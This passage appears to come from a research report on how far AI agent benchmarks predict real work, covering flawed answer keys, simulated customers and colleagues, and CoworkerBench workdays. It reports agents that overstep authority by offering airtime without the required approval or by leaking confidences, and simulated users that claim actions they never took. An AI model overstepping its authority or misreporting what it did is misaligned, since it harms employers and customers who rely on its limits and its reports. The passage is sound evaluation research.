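Mistakes in an answer key can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), experts checked two of the public benchmarks and found errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with published answers (62.8%). The Spider 2.0 answers have since been updated.

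One Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The stored query swaps the two numbers, so it searches for weather in Ukraine. An agent that wrote the correct query would fail.

Jin and Zhu then drew 100 BIRD examples at random, corrected the 48 that had errors, and retested 16 agents. Twelve scored higher, including CHESS, which went from 62% to 81%. In this sample, errors mostly made the agents look worse than they were, so correcting the public benchmark would widen its gap with private data. Errors in a private answer key would make the gap look wider than it is. BEAVER's key may contain some, since its reviewers agreed with each other about 83% of the time and settled the rest by majority vote.

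Code benchmarks have a similar problem with flawed tests, which were the other reason OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later did a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, using software that flags tasks likely to be faulty. If faulty tasks are more common in the commercial set, they cause some of the drop in scores on commercial code.

### Adding mess to tidy records

A fabricated dataset allows a cleaner experiment than a comparison between companies, because the tester can change one feature and nothing else. Bodensohn and colleagues did this with invoices and bank payments modeled on those in a real business system. For each of 2,000 pairs of an invoice and a payment, a model had to decide whether the payment was for that invoice.

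At first, every payment had the right amount, reference number and customer name, and paid exactly one invoice. The researchers then added typical mistakes, such as a missing digit in a reference number. Next they included payments that covered several invoices, and invoices that customers had paid in installments. Finally, they split the invoice details across several tables, as SAP does.

| F1 score | Llama 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-Mini |
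|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy records | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| With mistakes | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| With split payments | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| With several tables | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The kind of mistake in the records greatly affects GPT-4o's score. The score stayed at 0.97 when the only fault was a payment up to ten cents short, but fell to 0.57 when the only fault was a slightly different company name, such as "KL Technologies" for "Kim & Lee Technologies". Whether GPT-4o appears to cope well with messy records therefore depends on whether the test's builder adds random noise to the amounts or abbreviates the names. To predict performance at a particular firm, the builder would need to know which mistakes that firm's customers make and how often.

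The way the models failed changed less than their scores did. With split payments, the models still almost never matched a payment to the wrong invoice, but they missed many correct matches. A firm could rely on the matches the models found, but its staff would have to look for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues varied what agents could read in their simulated companies. Models that saw only the names and structure of the tables failed, because the business rules were in documents and a glossary. Giving them one retrieved document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and letting them search in several steps added another 12 to 20. In a real firm that has never written its rules down, an agent would presumably lose much of that gain. The gain also depends on how helpful the documents are, and those in the simulated companies usually name the exact table or column.

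The same software could measure how much other kinds of mess lower agents' scores. Up to 68% of the tasks in a company involve redundant copies of tables, and 64% involve statements that a later document has replaced. A tester could generate the company again without the old copies and ask the same questions.

### Do the rankings hold?

A buyer choosing between agents may not mind if every score is too high, as long as the best agent still ranks first. The four models ranked in the same order on the sports tables as on the SAP tables with 200 labels, although each model's F1 score was 0.48 to 0.66 points lower on the SAP tables.

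An easier public benchmark would have been a poor guide to how the models ranked on the SAP tables. On tables from the code-sharing site GitHub, the same models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, and GPT-4o-Mini, which was last on the SAP tables, tied for second. In the invoice test, which used fabricated data, GPT-4o-Mini was likewise second on the tidy records but last in every harder version. When all the models score close to perfect, their order is mostly noise, so a builder who leaves out the difficulties of real records makes it hard to tell the models apart.

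BEAVER offers a direct comparison of synthetic and real questions. Chen and colleagues tested four methods on both, again averaging over seven models.

| Method | Synthetic questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
| ReFoRCE | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Showing the model a few examples | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| DIN-SQL | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| DAIL-SQL | 3.6% | 3.1% |

The four methods rank in the same order on both sets of questions, and the synthetic scores are only slightly higher. This is encouraging for builders who have a company's real database but too few real questions. It is weaker evidence for fully fabricated companies, because both sets use the same real tables and the synthetic questions reuse pieces of real queries. The comparison also covers only four methods, and two unrelated rankings of four would match exactly one time in 24.

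Tuning a method to a public benchmark can hurt its performance elsewhere, as the last two methods in the table show. Both come with built-in examples suited to benchmarks such as Spider. On BEAVER, they did worse than showing the model a few examples, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the built-in examples. A developer who tunes an agent to one generator's companies takes the same risk.

Agents' rankings on public coding tasks only loosely match their rankings on commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 scored almost the same on the public tasks, at 42.7% and 41.8%, but on the commercial tasks GPT-5 scored 15.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9.1%. According to Morph, Muse Spark 1.1 leads on both sets, but GPT-5.4, which led on the public set until September 2026, is fourth on the commercial set.

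Rankings can also change without any change in the data. After Jin and Zhu corrected their 100 BIRD examples, the 16 agents moved an average of five places. CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first, and the second-place agent fell to eleventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Before the corrections, the ranking on the same 100 examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set of 1,534, so the sample was reasonably representative. A buyer who used the uncorrected ranking would have passed over one of the two best agents, even if the firm's own databases had looked exactly like BIRD's.

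## Can language models stand in for customers and colleagues?

Office work often depends on what other people say, so many synthetic organizations need simulated customers or colleagues. Testers usually have a second language model play these roles. In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether such models are valid stand-ins for people. Most of the evidence comes from customer service, where researchers have rerun the same tests with real people as customers.

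### How a simulated customer works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for an invented online shop and an invented airline. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction the agent cannot see.

In one task, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who is in debt, sad and "very brief". It also has private facts about her, including her postal code. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The model writes one message after each message from the agent, and sends a special marker to end the conversation. It never sees the agent's database searches.

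A successful conversation might go as follows. Mei asks for the return and the exchange together. The agent asks who she is, and she gives her name and postal code. The agent looks up her order and the prices of other beds and chairs. The shop's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent explains that she must choose. It tells her that the return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She picks the return and confirms it, and the agent enters it in the database.

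A program then checks that this return is the only change to the database and that the agent's messages contain both amounts. An agent that entered the return without asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy but still pass.

Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that proved ambiguous, so that each task would have only one correct outcome. A real customer might change her mind or argue for an exception, but Mei's instruction gives her no reason to do either.

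Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in all of k independent runs. For a task on which an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but fewer than 25% in all eight runs. The researchers set the agent's randomness to zero but not the customer's, so the customer's wording probably caused much of the variation between runs. Real customers vary more, so they might make an agent even less consistent.

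In a successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer can act as well as talk. A caller with a broken phone has to restart it or change its settings while the agent gives directions. The model playing the customer has its own tools, which allow only the actions possible on the simulated phone. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* reports that success rates fell by up to 25 points when agents had to work with the customer instead of alone. Some of that drop may come from the customer's mistakes, since the simulated caller made errors in 16% of conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% for the simulated shopper in the original benchmark. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, a later version in March 2026 corrected some tasks and added spoken conversations and a simulated bank.

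### Real people in the customer's role

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the shop's customers. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22. Each person received written instructions for four of 18 tasks and chatted with an agent running on GPT-4o.

The researchers chose the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with simulated customers. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate in those runs was 50%. With the US participants, it was 45.2%.

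The averages differ little because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Across the six levels, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 points on average.

Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks that looked impossible in simulation probably were not. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so fresh simulated runs of those tasks would be more likely to score above 60% than below it.

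In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people in the US play the customer across all 165 shop and airline tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

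Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave rates below 63.6%. These models did not behave much like the participants either, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates to trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator can therefore produce a lower, more plausible-looking score without being more realistic.

Both studies may understate the success rates with people because the participants were playing a part. Someone who overlooked a line of the instructions could fail the task, whereas a real customer knows which lamp she wants. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the people's mistakes, such as misunderstanding a question, would also happen in a real shop, but the study doesn't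 separate these from mistakes in role-playing.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model discard conversations in which the participant played the role badly. In a check against 51 conversations that a researcher labeled, the model wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject participants who were confused or curt, those who remained were easier to serve than the public would be.

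Participants also disagreed with the grading program. They considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and not done, or only partly done, in 33% of those it marked as passes. Participants couldn't inspect the database, so they may have missed a wrong refund. But the program doesn't measure whether the agent was efficient or pleasant, and participants rated such qualities nearly the same for passes and failures.

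### Differences between groups of customers

The agent in the study by Seshadri and colleagues succeeded much less often with some groups than with others. The table gives its success rate with each group, and the gap between that rate and its rate with simulated users, averaged over the six levels of difficulty.

| Participants | Success rate | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
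| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figure is less certain.

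Participants reported their own dialect, and the study does not identify which features of their messages caused trouble. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details more often for these speakers, in 39.0% of conversations compared with 25.2%. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not learn that some of its real customers get worse service.

Giving the simulated customer a nationality did not reliably help. When Seshadri and colleagues added a typical name and a city to the instructions, the average gap shrank by 7.9 points for India but grew by 8.6 for Kenya.

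### How simulated customers differ from people

In one task from the study by Zhou and colleagues, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postal code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in a full sentence and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

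About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People used words such as "please" or "sorry" in 15.3% of their messages, while GPT-4o used them in 49.0%.

Simulated customers also put up with more than human ones do. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the human participant answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized for not knowing the right one, then told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

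Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put agents in "easy mode" by being forthcoming, cooperative and clear. The evidence that simulated customers inflate agents' scores is fairly good for general-purpose models, but it is less clear which of these habits is responsible. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) compared conversations in which the simulated customer volunteered information with conversations in which it waited to be asked. The agent's success rate was about 4 points lower, on average, when the customer volunteered information, though in some tests it was higher. The two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways, but this is some evidence against volunteered information being the main cause of the inflated scores. Simulated customers may help more by keeping track of what they want, which would fit the finding that people caused more of the failures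 themselves than simulated customers did.

Instructing a model to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and revealed information more gradually, but it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do and showed less emotion than before. Its score for overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to limit its polite phrases. Afterwards, 11 of the 18 tasks were at a different level of difficulty, although some would probably have changed level in any repeat of the runs.

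A better check may be to see how a simulated customer reacts to bad service. Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes training a simulator only on conversations with a good agent, then pairing it with a bad one. If the simulator is realistic, the frustration it expresses should rise about as much as people's did with the bad agent.

### Changing only the simulator

Testers can measure how much a score depends on the model that plays the customer, even without comparing that model to real people. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the simulated user as part of the measuring instrument. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

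Jain and Sandhu did the same with GPT-5.5 as the agent, seven models as the customer, and 375 tasks in a shop, an airline, a phone company and a bank. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer model. Without GPT-5.4-mini as a customer, the lowest score would be 72.0%, and the range would be about half as wide. In the shop, the agent scored between 58.8% and 88.6%. They ran each task only once with each customer model, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points over the shop's 114 tasks.

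Jain and Sandhu also measured how often the simulated customers followed their instructions. For each task, a language model wrote four to eight criteria, such as not inventing facts and not giving details before the agent asks. A customer's fidelity score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion. The best model scored 86.4% and the worst 59.9%. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one rule.

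Giving information too early was the most common violation. One phone customer opened by stating his name and number, although finding out who is calling is part of the agent's job. In successful conversations with customers who gave information too early, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. It received the same score for doing less of the work the task was meant to test.

Simulated customers abandoned or changed their goal less often, but this lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points. A customer that breaks its instructions can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better. Some customers also reported things that had not happened. One said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never used the tool for that, so the mode stayed on.

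In Jain and Sandhu's study, all seven models playing customers followed their instructions less often at the phone company than in the shop, whereas *τ²-Bench* had reported fewer customer errors at the phone company. The two studies count different things. Tools can stop a simulated customer from doing something impossible to the phone, but not from talking too soon. Jain and Sandhu also used a language model for grading, and it sometimes failed to notice when a customer had skipped a required action.

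### When control matters more than likeness

Testers who use simulated customers can reply that they are comparing agents, so the customer doesn't have to be lifelike as long as it is the same for every agent. Human participants would add noise, since one agent might happen to get more patient people than another. If a simulated customer raises every agent's success rate by 10 points, the differences between agents are still correct.

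The reply works when the simulator helps or hinders all the agents about equally. This is plausible for two versions of an agent that talk to customers in the same way but search the database differently. It is less plausible when the agents handle people differently, as in this made-up example:

| Agent | With forthcoming simulated customers | With real customers |
|---|---|---|
| A, which asks for missing details | 75% | 65% |
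| B, which guesses missing details | 78% | 50% |

The simulated customers supply the details before B has to guess, so the test ranks the wrong agent first. Training could make this worse if developers reward agents for success with customers who volunteer everything, because those agents would have little reason to learn to ask questions. Jain and Sandhu raised this concern but did not train agents to test it.

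The human studies show that tests with simulated customers can give the wrong success rate. They can't show whether such tests also rank agents in the wrong order, because each study used only one agent with its human participants.

*EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle other people's emotions, compares model rankings from two simulators and from human participants. The simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only after the researchers excluded each simulator's scores for its own model, which were too generous. Their correlations with the human ranking were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70. Trying a second simulator is therefore a useful check, but it does not replace testing with people. The same agreement may also not hold for different tasks, such as processing returns.

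Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for a broad comparison of agents, then having people play the customers in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This would cost much less than using people throughout.

Control over simulated customers also helps testers find weaknesses. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* describes simulated customers that ask for unavailable services, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but still supply everything the agent needs to finish the task. Leading agents did significantly worse with these customers, which reveals a weakness even if the tester doesn't know how common such customers are.

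### From customers to colleagues

These comparisons with people all involve strangers who want one thing and reply at once. Colleagues have their own work and may know things the agent shouldn't pass on. In the tax task described earlier, the simulated finance director answers when the agent writes to him. A real director might be on leave, answer only one of the two questions, or ask why the agent needs to know.

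*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) uses code to control when simulated colleagues act. Agents' scores did not change significantly when a different model played the colleagues, which suggests that the scores do not depend on one model's quirks. But if every model plays colleagues who are more patient than real ones, swapping models would not reveal it.

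## How much of a job does a simulated workday test?

Simulated colleagues let testers examine a part of office work that has little to do with skill at the task itself. In *Harder than the Task*, Barres and colleagues describe a human resources employee who has to set employees' service dates after a merger. (A service date is the day from which a company counts someone's years of employment.) This is easy if the employee has the rules and permission to decide. But the employee may have to gather the answer from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and whom the employee asks first may matter because of a deadline.

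Technical difficulty is whatever is still hard about a task once a worker has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from other people's knowledge, authority and interests. Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organizationally easy, and setting the service dates is the reverse.

### How many benchmarks include organizational difficulty?

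Barres and colleagues collected 522 prominent benchmarks from two public indexes, from conference papers that received awards or featured presentations, and from the model releases of five large laboratories. They looked for six features of organizational work: dependence on other people's tasks, scattered or conflicting information, authority, timing, conflicting interests, and conditions that change during the work.

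A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each benchmark's paper and coded every feature at three levels. It had to copy a supporting quotation for each positive answer, and software discarded answers whose quotation was not in the paper.

| At least one of the six features | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The paper mentions it anywhere | 312 | 60% |
| The builders say that the benchmark includes it | 118 | 23% |
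| The builders report a separate result for it | 81 | 16% |

When the model coded 40 of the papers a second time, its codes for whether a benchmark includes a feature matched the first set 94% of the time. This suggests the coding is repeatable, though the model could make the same mistake twice. The model worked only from the papers, so it would miss an approval step that exists in the tasks but that the builders never described.

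Even the 118 benchmarks cover a narrow range, and about half include only one feature. All 27 that include authority use formal authority, most often a written policy that the agent must follow. Of the 66 that involve scattered or conflicting information, only four have colleagues who hold any of it. Outside the best-known benchmarks, the researchers chose 523 conference benchmarks because they looked organizational or used games, and 77% of these include at least one feature.

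### A day in the seat

Barres also leads the CoworkerBench team, which tries to fill this gap. Both papers come partly from Mercor, which makes benchmarks, so the count of what other benchmarks lack also helps make the case for CoworkerBench.

CoworkerBench has 100 tasks, each a working day in a small invented organization. The agent takes one position, such as a television station's programming director, and the tasks cover 60 occupations. The agent starts with its name, its job and a folder of background material, and it gets its work through email, chat and a calendar instead of a list of things to do. Across the tasks, language models play 482 colleagues, each with a role, some authority and goals.

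Colleagues who act freely would make the test hard to repeat, so software controls when they act. A colleague gets a turn only when something the agent sends or changes reaches them, or when the task's script gives them one. One colleague's message cannot prompt another to act. The clock moves only when the agent does something, and each of the agent's turns advances it by 30 simulated seconds, however long the model takes to respond. An agent that misses a deadline has therefore usually waited too long or done things in the wrong order.

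The models that play the colleagues choose most of their own words. Each colleague also has written rules, which its model never sees, for checking what the model says. For example, one colleague must not agree before 10:30 a.m. to leave a dashboard unchanged.

After each run, software checks whether the scripted events happened as written. Barres et al. discard the run if a simulated colleague changed a line that the script fixes word for word, or if the system lost a colleague's turn. In one set of 810 runs they discarded 12, nine of them because the service running the agent's model had failed. They do not discard a run just because a simulated colleague broke a hidden rule. An audit found that such a break could have affected the grade in 23 of the 798 remaining runs, and leaving those 23 out changed no agent's success rate by more than 0.6 points.

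The tasks have 566 checks in all, with one to 19 per task. About 29% of the checks forbid something, such as revealing a confidence. A language model judges each check from the records the run leaves, and the agent passes the day only if it passes every check.

### Right once or right every time

In one task, a network broadcast displaces a local show in which an advertiser had bought time. The programming director has to rebuild the schedule, tell several departments and deal with the advertiser. The director may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The agent can learn this rule from the advertiser's contract, which is in its files.

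OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, did this workday three times. It passed every check once. In the other two runs, it offered airtime without approval, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

The usual measure for repeated attempts, pass@3, counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds, so the agent gets full credit here. It gets none under the stricter pass^3, which requires all three runs to succeed. Its single-run success rate on this task is one in three. A firm would care most about pass^3 or the single-run rate, because it can't repeat the day and keep the best version.

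Astra, the best of the eleven models tested, passed 68.2% of days on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% and every time on 50.0%. If it had the same 68.2% chance on every task, it would succeed at least once on about 97% of them and every time on about 32%. The real figures are closer together because Astra handles some situations dependably and never handles others. A single trial could mislead a firm on the remaining 34% of tasks, where Astra succeeds on some runs and fails on others.

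### Getting the work done and staying within bounds

In Barres and colleagues' tests, the models passed an average of 92.8% of technical checks but only 69.7% of organizational ones. They did worst on organizational checks that involve discretion and fairness, such as keeping a secret or raising a colleague's mistake in private.

| Kind of check | Checks | Average model | Three strongest configurations |
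|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organizational, other than discretion | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% |

(A configuration is a model at a particular level of reasoning effort.)

The gap is this large partly because the researchers chose everyday work that is technically easy and made dealing with colleagues the hard part. A benchmark with harder spreadsheets and easier colleagues could reverse the result. But the gap does show that an agent can do nearly all the technical work and still fail the workday. On tasks with both kinds of check, the three strongest configurations passed every technical check in 79% of the runs they failed.

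Claude Opus 5.5 first classified which checks were technical, and then one of the researchers revised its codes, which raised the number of technical checks from 173 to 238. The result doesn't depend on this revision, because every configuration also did worse on organizational checks under the model's original coding.

Two further findings suggest that a general capability score is a poor guide to discretion. Across nine models, more reasoning effort cut failures to do something required by 30%, but cut failures to hold back by only 10%. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' results with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had a correlation of 0.30 with how often models passed the checks on keeping confidences, and 0.87 with how often they passed all the other checks. The finding about confidences rests on only 36 checks, and the difference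 between the correlations was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the models used to select the tasks and their direct successors, leaving nine models.

### How realistic is the day?

Outside reviewers considered the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. But when one reviewer doubted that a task was realistic, the other shared the doubt only 30% of the time. The researchers revised tasks after the reviews, so the ratings apply to earlier versions.

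As a better check, 54 American professionals in business and finance worked 254 simulated workdays in the agent's role, covering 36 of the tasks. They rated the days' realism 3.8 out of 5 on average. They commonly complained that the simulated colleagues were terser and more formal than real ones, that they could attend meetings only through chat, and that the hierarchy rules were stricter than at their own workplaces.

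The complaint about hierarchy affects how to interpret the scores. In a separate experiment, five models read records of Astra's two failed advertiser days without seeing the checks, and every time they judged that the agent had handled the day well. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, reasoned that the director had the authority to schedule the slot. The contract in this task doesn't give the director that authority, so the failures are fair. But the same behavior would do less harm at a station where programming directors routinely make such offers.

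These ratings measure only resemblance to work, and most participants had little experience of the situations they were rating. They had never encountered the situation before on 98 of the 254 days, and they encountered it regularly on only 61.

Participants explained 286 of the checks they missed, and said they would definitely or probably have met 204 of them in their own jobs. If they are right, the simulation makes competent people look much worse than they are, and it might do the same to agents. However, participants judged their own performance poorly. They overestimated their scores by 27 points on average, and their estimates bore no relation to their actual scores. Comparing participants' scores with their managers' ratings would test more directly whether the simulation predicts performance at work.

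### People against agents

The study also compares people with agents, but the clock makes this comparison unfair. Simulated time ran eight times as fast as real time for participants, so a working day took up to an hour. A participant who read a contract for five minutes used up 40 simulated minutes, while an agent could read it in one turn, which took 30 simulated seconds. Participants were also new to each company, whereas an employee would already know its products, customers and staff.

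Under these conditions, 21 people working alone on eight tasks met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of the days. With an AI assistant that could read their mail and act for them, they met 59.6% of the checks and fully passed 24.4% of the days. Astra alone passed 54.0% of days on the same tasks. The human figures are best read as a minimum.

The differences between kinds of check are more informative than the totals. The next table covers 186 workdays, and the participant had the assistant on 126 of them.

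| Checks passed | People | Average model | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational, other than discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The average model does much better than people on everything except discretion, where they are level. A fast clock probably hurts people most when they have to read files and update records, and less when they have to keep a secret. At a normal pace, people might therefore do better than the average model on discretion, though not necessarily better than Astra. Nobody in the study worked at a normal pace, so this is untested.

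### What the scores leave uncertain

The researchers chose the 100 tasks from 3,354 candidates generated by coding agents, keeping only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once. All four models had failed 46 of them. This selection makes the benchmark better at separating strong models, but it removes the uneventful days that make up much of most jobs. A firm therefore can't conclude from Astra's 68.2% that the agent would mishandle about one ordinary day in three. The selection may also have favored models that weren't used in it. Three of the four models used are among the eleven that the researchers later compared, and the fourth is an earlier version of another of the eleven.

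The judge can make mistakes too, and it was lenient on the runs that people reviewed. Pairs of reviewers, after discussion, failed eight of the 73 runs that it had passed. Those runs came from two models, mostly on earlier versions of the tasks, so the error rate may not apply exactly to the published scores. It still suggests that the judge's leniency makes the published success rates somewhat too high, whereas the selection of tasks makes them too low as estimates for ordinary work.

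The evidence that scores don't depend on which model plays the colleagues is also limited. Barres et al. tested three agents on 30 tasks, with each of three models playing the colleagues. They found no significant change, but the margins of error ranged from 6.5 to 13.6 points either way. The largest change was for Kimi K3.1, whose success rate fell from 28.9% to 14.4%. Chance could explain much of that drop, since the same agent's rate differed by 12.2 points between two sets of runs with identical colleagues. The results therefore rule out very large effects but not moderate ones.

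### Giving agents everything an employee can see

CoworkerBench adds people to the test, while *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) examines what happens when an agent has to work among all of a company's files. Hua and Lian removed identifying details from a real firm's donated records, rewrote the documents, and used them to reconstruct a pharmaceutical company. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the firm. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, as benchmark builders usually do.

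The experts typically picked about nine files, while an employee in some of the positions could see 775. Hua and Lian ran three agents on every task with the experts' selections and again with everything the employee could see, for 192 runs in all.

| | Experts' files | All the employee's files |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
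| Criteria passed when it had read that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The extra files lowered scores because agents more often failed to find what they needed. Once they had found it, the irrelevant material did not seem to hurt them. A test builder who supplies only the relevant files therefore does part of the agent's job. The extra files also widened Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 7.7 points to 14.2, although the ranking of the three agents stayed the same.

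Careful selection can also make a task harder. In one task, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' files, possibly because the experts had left out records that explained the evidence. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed a task's pass rate by an average of 6.6 points. So a benchmark's score depends partly on who assembled its files, and most benchmarks provide no way to measure this effect.

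The 8.7-point drop is based on eight tasks from one company and has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The company also has no live colleagues, and nobody else changes its files while the agent works.

### Spreading knowledge and authority across people

In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) ran the same 18 tasks from τ-bench's simulated online shop in three ways, changing only how the agent could get them done. In the first, the agent used the shop's tools itself. In the second, it had to ask a single colleague who held all the tools. In the third, six colleagues each held some of the tools and information, and the agent had to find out who could do what. The rule for success stayed the same. The database had to end in the right state, and on seven of the tasks a language model also judged requirements written in ordinary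 language.

Average success over four OpenAI models was 83% with direct access, 74% with one colleague and 45% with six. The models differed greatly in how much they lost:

| Model | One colleague | Six colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol score about the same when one colleague can do everything, but they are 52 points apart when the agent has to work out whom to ask. A buyer whose staff each hold only some of the knowledge and authority could therefore learn little from a benchmark in which one interface provides both. The drops for the two newest models are small enough to be due to chance, and future models may lose even less.

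In 94 of the 118 failed runs with six colleagues, the agent never got as far as trying to change the database. In the most common pattern, it approached the right colleague but did not get the information it needed. Hsu and Lu can't tell how often the agent asked badly and how often the simulated colleague answered badly, because no person checked the replies.

The six colleagues also never refer the agent to someone else, so asking the wrong person leads nowhere. Real colleagues often suggest whom to try next, so the 45% may overstate how much scattered knowledge hinders the agent, even though real organizations have many more than six people to choose from.

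ORGWorld, an anonymous benchmark still under review, covers one occupation and scripts its simulated colleagues' lines, according to Barres and colleagues. Fixed lines remove the risk that the model playing a colleague will improvise, so the failures that Hsu and Lu could not assign would be easier to explain. But a colleague with fixed lines can't misunderstand a badly worded question or give in to a good argument. ORGWorld also has no colleagues whose interests conflict with the agent's, so it would not test whether an agent resists pressure from someone who wants the wrong thing.

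### What one day leaves out

In all of these tests, the agent's conduct has no effect on how people treat it on later days. In a real company, an employee who promises airtime without permission may find that the sales manager starts checking every email and shares less information. A colleague in CoworkerBench can email another about the agent, but the recipient reads the message only when the agent or the script next gives them a turn. Each run starts afresh, so colleagues don't remember mistakes from the previous one. Reputation could help an agent as well as harm it. Colleagues may stop confiding in an agent they learn is careless with confidences, or stop making a reliable one wait for approval.

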